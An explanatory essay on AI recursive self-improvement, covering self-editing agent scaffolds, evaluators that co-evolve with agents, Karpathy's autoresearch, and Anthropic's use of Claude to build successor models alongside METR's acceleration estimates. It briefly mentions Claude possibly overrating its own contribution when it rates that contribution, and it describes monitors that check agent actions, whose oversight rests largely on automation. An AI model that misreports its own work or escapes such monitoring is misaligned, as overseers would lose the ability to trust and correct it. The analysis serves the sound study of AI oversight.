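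If such gains compounded, a hyperagent with earlier experience should pull further ahead over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this by letting the transferred hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. The earlier experience gave them a head start, but they reached 0.64, which was not significantly higher than the 0.61 reached by hyperagents that started from scratch.

Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and scoring were fixed. When the system could rewrite its rule for choosing parents, it did somewhat better than with random choice and somewhat worse than with the hand-written rule, though these differences could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

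### Changing the test

Progress can also stop because the test no longer distinguishes better agents from worse ones. Alex Iacob, a PhD student, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that an agent can "only get as good as the test that scores it". In one experiment, an AI system wrote scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer judged them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the set used to guide the search, so a better writer could not have scored higher.

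In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators improve along with the agents. The system keeps one evaluator fixed for a period and uses it to judge the agents. At the end of the period, it tests that evaluator and possible replacements on examples with known answers, such as proofs graded by people. If a replacement does best, the system switches to it and deletes the scores that the old one gave.

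The program can edit its agents, its evaluators and the meta agent that does the editing. The language model, the known answers and the code that runs the comparison stay fixed.

The main coding experiment used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the DeepSWE benchmark. With the model at its low-effort setting, in which it reasons only briefly, the new system's best agent solved 82.1 percent of the test tasks. A search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0 percent, and the model with a simple scaffold reached 68.8 percent. But there were only 28 test tasks, so the new system solved just two more than the fixed-evaluator search, 23 against 21. On the Polyglot benchmark, the new system solved 119 of 166 tasks and the fixed-evaluator search solved 116.

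The improved AI reviewers may have contributed little to the DeepSWE result. Each agent's code was judged by a reviewer and also run through the benchmark's own tests. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 percent of the code that failed those tests, so their judgments gave the search almost no guidance. The best coding agent appeared before the last reviewer, which was much better, took over. Work on the reviewers may have helped in another way, because 83 percent of the accepted code changes affected parts that the reviewer and the coding agent shared. The difference was two tasks, so luck is also a plausible explanation.

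The case for changing the evaluator is stronger where no automatic test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of papers from the best new writer, compared with 21.8 percent from the writer guided by a fixed reviewer, but no human judged the papers. In proof writing, the best agent averaged 4.03 points out of 7 from the two graders that hadn't developed alongside it, about the same as the 4.08 for a hand-designed system.

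Changing the evaluator allows more improvement, but the amount is still limited because the known answers stay fixed. If there are 100 known answers and each new evaluator must get more of them right than the last, there can be at most 100 replacements. Iacob and colleagues try to go further by also rewarding reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with human and AI papers, but it was 80 percent accurate on human papers, down from 84 percent for the reviewer it replaced. Without known answers, it is hard to tell whether a stricter reviewer is a better one.

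The expense of testing also limits how fast these systems can improve. In the DeepSWE search, testing accounted for about 96 percent of model use, weighted by price, and making the edits accounted for the rest. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents.

### An agent that works on a different model

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a different, small language model. The agent can edit only the training script, which defines the model's structure and how it learns. A person writes the agent's instructions in another file. The agent can't change the data preparation or the evaluation, or install new software (techntrek, 2026).

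The agent makes a change, trains the small model for five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the result is better and discards it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. According to Garry's List, the successful changes accumulate in a version history, so each experiment builds on the earlier ones. In one run of about two days, the agent made hundreds of edits and kept about twenty, according to Mentat's *autoresearch*.

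In Autoresearch, an agent works on improving AI without editing itself. It can do the whole job without reading its own scaffold or weights, and neither changes. Only the small model's weights change, and each experiment trains that model from scratch.

This setup is only part of a loop in which an AI builds its successor, though. The small model is far less capable than the agent and never takes over the agent's job, so training the small model better doesn't produce a better researcher. The five-minute limit also favours changes that help a small model learn quickly, and these may not help in a training run lasting months.

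### How far the gains went

In all the systems in the table, the model that did the editing kept the same weights throughout.

| System | What it could rewrite | How it judged changes | Did the gains level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Its improver program | Average score on set tasks | Too few rounds to tell |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Coding benchmarks | Not tested beyond 80 rounds |
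| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including the editing procedure | Fixed tasks and scoring | Yes, within a few hundred rounds |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its scaffold, editing procedure and evaluators | Benchmarks and changing evaluators, checked against known answers | On DeepSWE, nothing better after about a fifth of the search |
| Autoresearch | Another model's training script | Prediction of unseen text | Unclear after two days |

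Iacob and colleagues emphasise that the Red Queen Gödel Machine kept improving after the search with a fixed evaluator had plateaued. But it produced its best coding agent after using about 590 million of the roughly 2,900 million tokens (units of text, again weighted by price) in the full search. About half of the editing came after that, and none of it produced an agent that the system rated higher. Changing the evaluator seems to have delayed the plateau in this experiment without preventing it.

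A better scaffold may mostly help a model use abilities it already has. The best DeepSWE scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 13 points at low effort, 9 at medium effort and only 3 at high effort. The best Polyglot agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model used in that search, but added only about one point for each of two Claude models that had started with much higher scores. The best SWE-bench agent is an exception because it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent, but that model's low starting score left plenty of room for improvement.

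These experiments show that a program can improve its scaffold, and that letting improved versions do the editing can increase the gains on measured tasks. They can't show that the process would continue without limit, because the model stayed the same and people supplied the tasks or the known answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, which would amount to building a successor. They didn't try this because training is so expensive.

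## How AI companies now use models to build the next models

AI companies routinely pay for the kind of training run that was too expensive for Zhang, Hu and colleagues, and their existing models now do much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on this work. Its *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The definition doesn't mention a model rewriting its own code. Anthropic says its models haven't reached this point, though they already do a large part of the work.

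### One turn of the loop

People first choose a goal, such as making the next model better at long programming tasks, and decide which ideas for achieving it are worth testing. Anthropic thinks its staff are still better than Claude at this kind of judgement.

Claude writes much of the training code. An engineer can describe a problem loosely and let Claude find a method. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs before it enters the shared codebase. People review code too, but Claude now produces it so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

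Models can also help prepare the data for both stages of training. As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a network first goes through basic training on text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. For example, a model can filter out poor text for the first stage, and for the second it can write practice problems that a program can grade.

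Companies try out ideas on small models before they pay for a full training run. Anthropic tests each new Claude on a miniature version of this work. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

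The company then starts the full run, which may take months. Claude can help keep it running. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster. Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

The training run produces a new file of weights and leaves the old model's file unchanged, so copies of the old model can keep working while people test the new one. If the new model is better, it takes over the old one's work and the cycle repeats.

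The table shows how far a model meets the four conditions at each stage.

| Stage | Read | Understand | Write | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Plans and past results | Less well than senior researchers | Can propose experiments | People decide |
| Training code | Yes | Well enough to match human code | Yes | Partial, since reviewers can reject changes |
| Training data | Yes | In part | Yes | People decide what to use |
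| Small experiments | Yes | Well, if there is a clear score | Yes | Often, within limits that people set |
| Full training run | Settings and logs | In part | Through code and data | People decide to start it |
| The new model's weights | Not needed, since it can test the model | Only in fragments | Through training | People decide whether to use them |
| The working model's own weights | Not needed | Only in fragments | No | No |

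A model comes closest to meeting all four conditions in small experiments where it works on other models. It meets none of them for its own weights, but AI companies still use models to build the next ones.

People still have authority over goals and large commitments, but software now approves most of the individual steps. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, describes a monitor that checks AI agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Because people read so few of the transcripts, that oversight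 already depends heavily on the monitors.

### A small saving in training

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an early example of this loop, in May 2025. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, a calculation that Google's computers repeat many times while training Gemini. This made the calculation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

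Unlike the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch, the Gemini models had therefore slightly sped up the training of their own successors, while their own weights stayed the same. The saving was small because the calculation that AlphaEvolve improved seems to have taken only about 5 percent of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved only that much.

### How much of the work Claude does

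By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines it could trace to Claude. This count probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and other programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines. In an October securities filing, the company said Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September.

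Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's share of all its AI research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measurements for the public, along with the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. According to IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude judge then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

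By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude models did both the investigation and the rating, so any tendency to overrate their own contribution would affect the result. The percentage also gives little information about which tasks matter most. If the researchers continue to make the few decisions that determine whether a new model succeeds, AI could lead most of the work and still depend on the researchers.

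### Why more code doesn't bring equally fast progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more code of little value. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code.

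Some of the extra code is useful but doesn't speed up work on the next model. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would have done without Claude, so they didn't free four years of anyone's time for other research.

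Researchers also do much besides coding. In a July note, METR (2026) considered a researcher who spent half the time on coding before AI and now produces eight times as much code. Under a standard economic formula, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, assuming each line is worth as much as before. If eight times as much code is worth only three times as much, the formula gives about 1.7.

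Another approach is to ask the staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People can also be wrong about whether a tool helps at all. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although newer tools speed them up.

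Even if researchers become much faster, overall AI progress speeds up by less. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what it would take to double overall progress. Suppose progress is 100 points a year, half from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps contributing 50 points, software must contribute 150 for the total to reach 200, so software progress must triple.

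Software research needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments follows its previous trend, researchers must work about nine times as fast for software progress to triple. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the required speedup is even larger. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about ten times as fast.

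Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as researchers working about 40 times as fast, and estimates that about 5 times would be enough. By either estimate, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March wouldn't have doubled the pace of progress.

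### The pace at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

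METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

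Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, 80 percent of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

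The attribution to AI is the weakest part of the finding, because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other AI developers. Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, companies began to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to rely more on reinforcement learning. A new training technique could have had a similar effect in 2025. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and still attributed most of the speedup to AI, which gives the claim some support, but their estimate is a judgement.

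Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

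### Research that has no automatic score

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which usually have answers that a program can check. The writer Eryk Salvaggio argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that companies train models specifically for such tasks. During training, a program checks the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct ones. This works well for code and mathematics, but it doesn't show that the models are also improving at the less checkable parts of AI research.

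In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between how well the weak supervisor would do alone and how well the strong model does when people train it on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 percent, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

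In the other experiment, which Salvaggio describes, researchers gave agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to decide what evidence would answer each question, collect it and judge the results, and the papers' human authors graded the work. The agents could do the engineering but failed at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that clearly weren't working.

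Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, then asked various models what to do next. In 64 percent of cases, a Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. The best model from November 2025 scored 51 percent. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

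Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. An improvement loop needs a way to distinguish better changes from worse ones, and he thinks a model can't yet provide this equally well for every part of its own design. Many copies of one model may also settle on the same few ideas. This is a danger for a closed system, but people and experiments keep bringing new information into Anthropic's loop.

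Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on what we include in the system, as it does with Drexler's automated services. No single model improves itself, since one set of weights helps to produce another, but the company as a whole does, and it includes the people who choose the problems. The main difference from Drexler's prediction is that one general model can do the work of many separate services.

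Anthropic expects the loop to speed up progress even if Claude never learns to choose good problems. Important new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does most of that work, each researcher can direct far more of it. This seems right, but the company's progress would still be limited by how fast its people chose good directions.

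### Whether the loop can keep accelerating

A company that doubles its rate of progress may continue at the new speed without accelerating further. The kind of intelligence explosion that the growth models describe requires each gain to make the next one come sooner.

Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that automated AI research could fit a year of progress into weeks. They said this was far from certain, and that limited computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

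The same month, the writer Ramez Naam gave a sceptical answer in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the simplest kind of loop, each gain would then lead to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, an initial gain of 10 points would add 2 more, then 0.4, and the total would never pass 12.5.

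Naam's reason is diminishing returns. He argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace and that ideas are getting harder to find, so they might need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In the growth models' terms, he thinks the returns to research are far too low for an intelligence explosion.

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, found it cogent but thought it depended on many assumptions, and he remained agnostic. He also doubted the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

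METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, undermines Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, but it doesn't directly test his estimate of the feedback. AI might have doubled the pace once by taking over a large block of routine work. After that, harder problems could use up the benefit of each new model.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the assessment shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The evidence on the second step is weaker. Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, so a shortage of chips hasn't made extra labour useless, but chips could still limit progress to several times today's pace. He revised the third step, which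 Naam's diminishing returns affect, only slightly upward. Davidson concludes that a self-accelerating loop has become more likely but that the evidence could still "go either way".

Lifland and colleagues are less cautious and now expect that in 2027 a company could replace all its human researchers with AI and do better than it would with the best human team working without AI. One of their methods gives late 2027 by simply extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads. But those figures cover only a few months, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

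These forecasts all depend on whether successive models keep speeding up research more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. None of them requires a model to edit its own weights. One year of faster progress at one company is too short a record to settle whether models will keep outpacing that difficulty. Naam would find a second doubling much harder to explain if computing power were still growing at its old rate.
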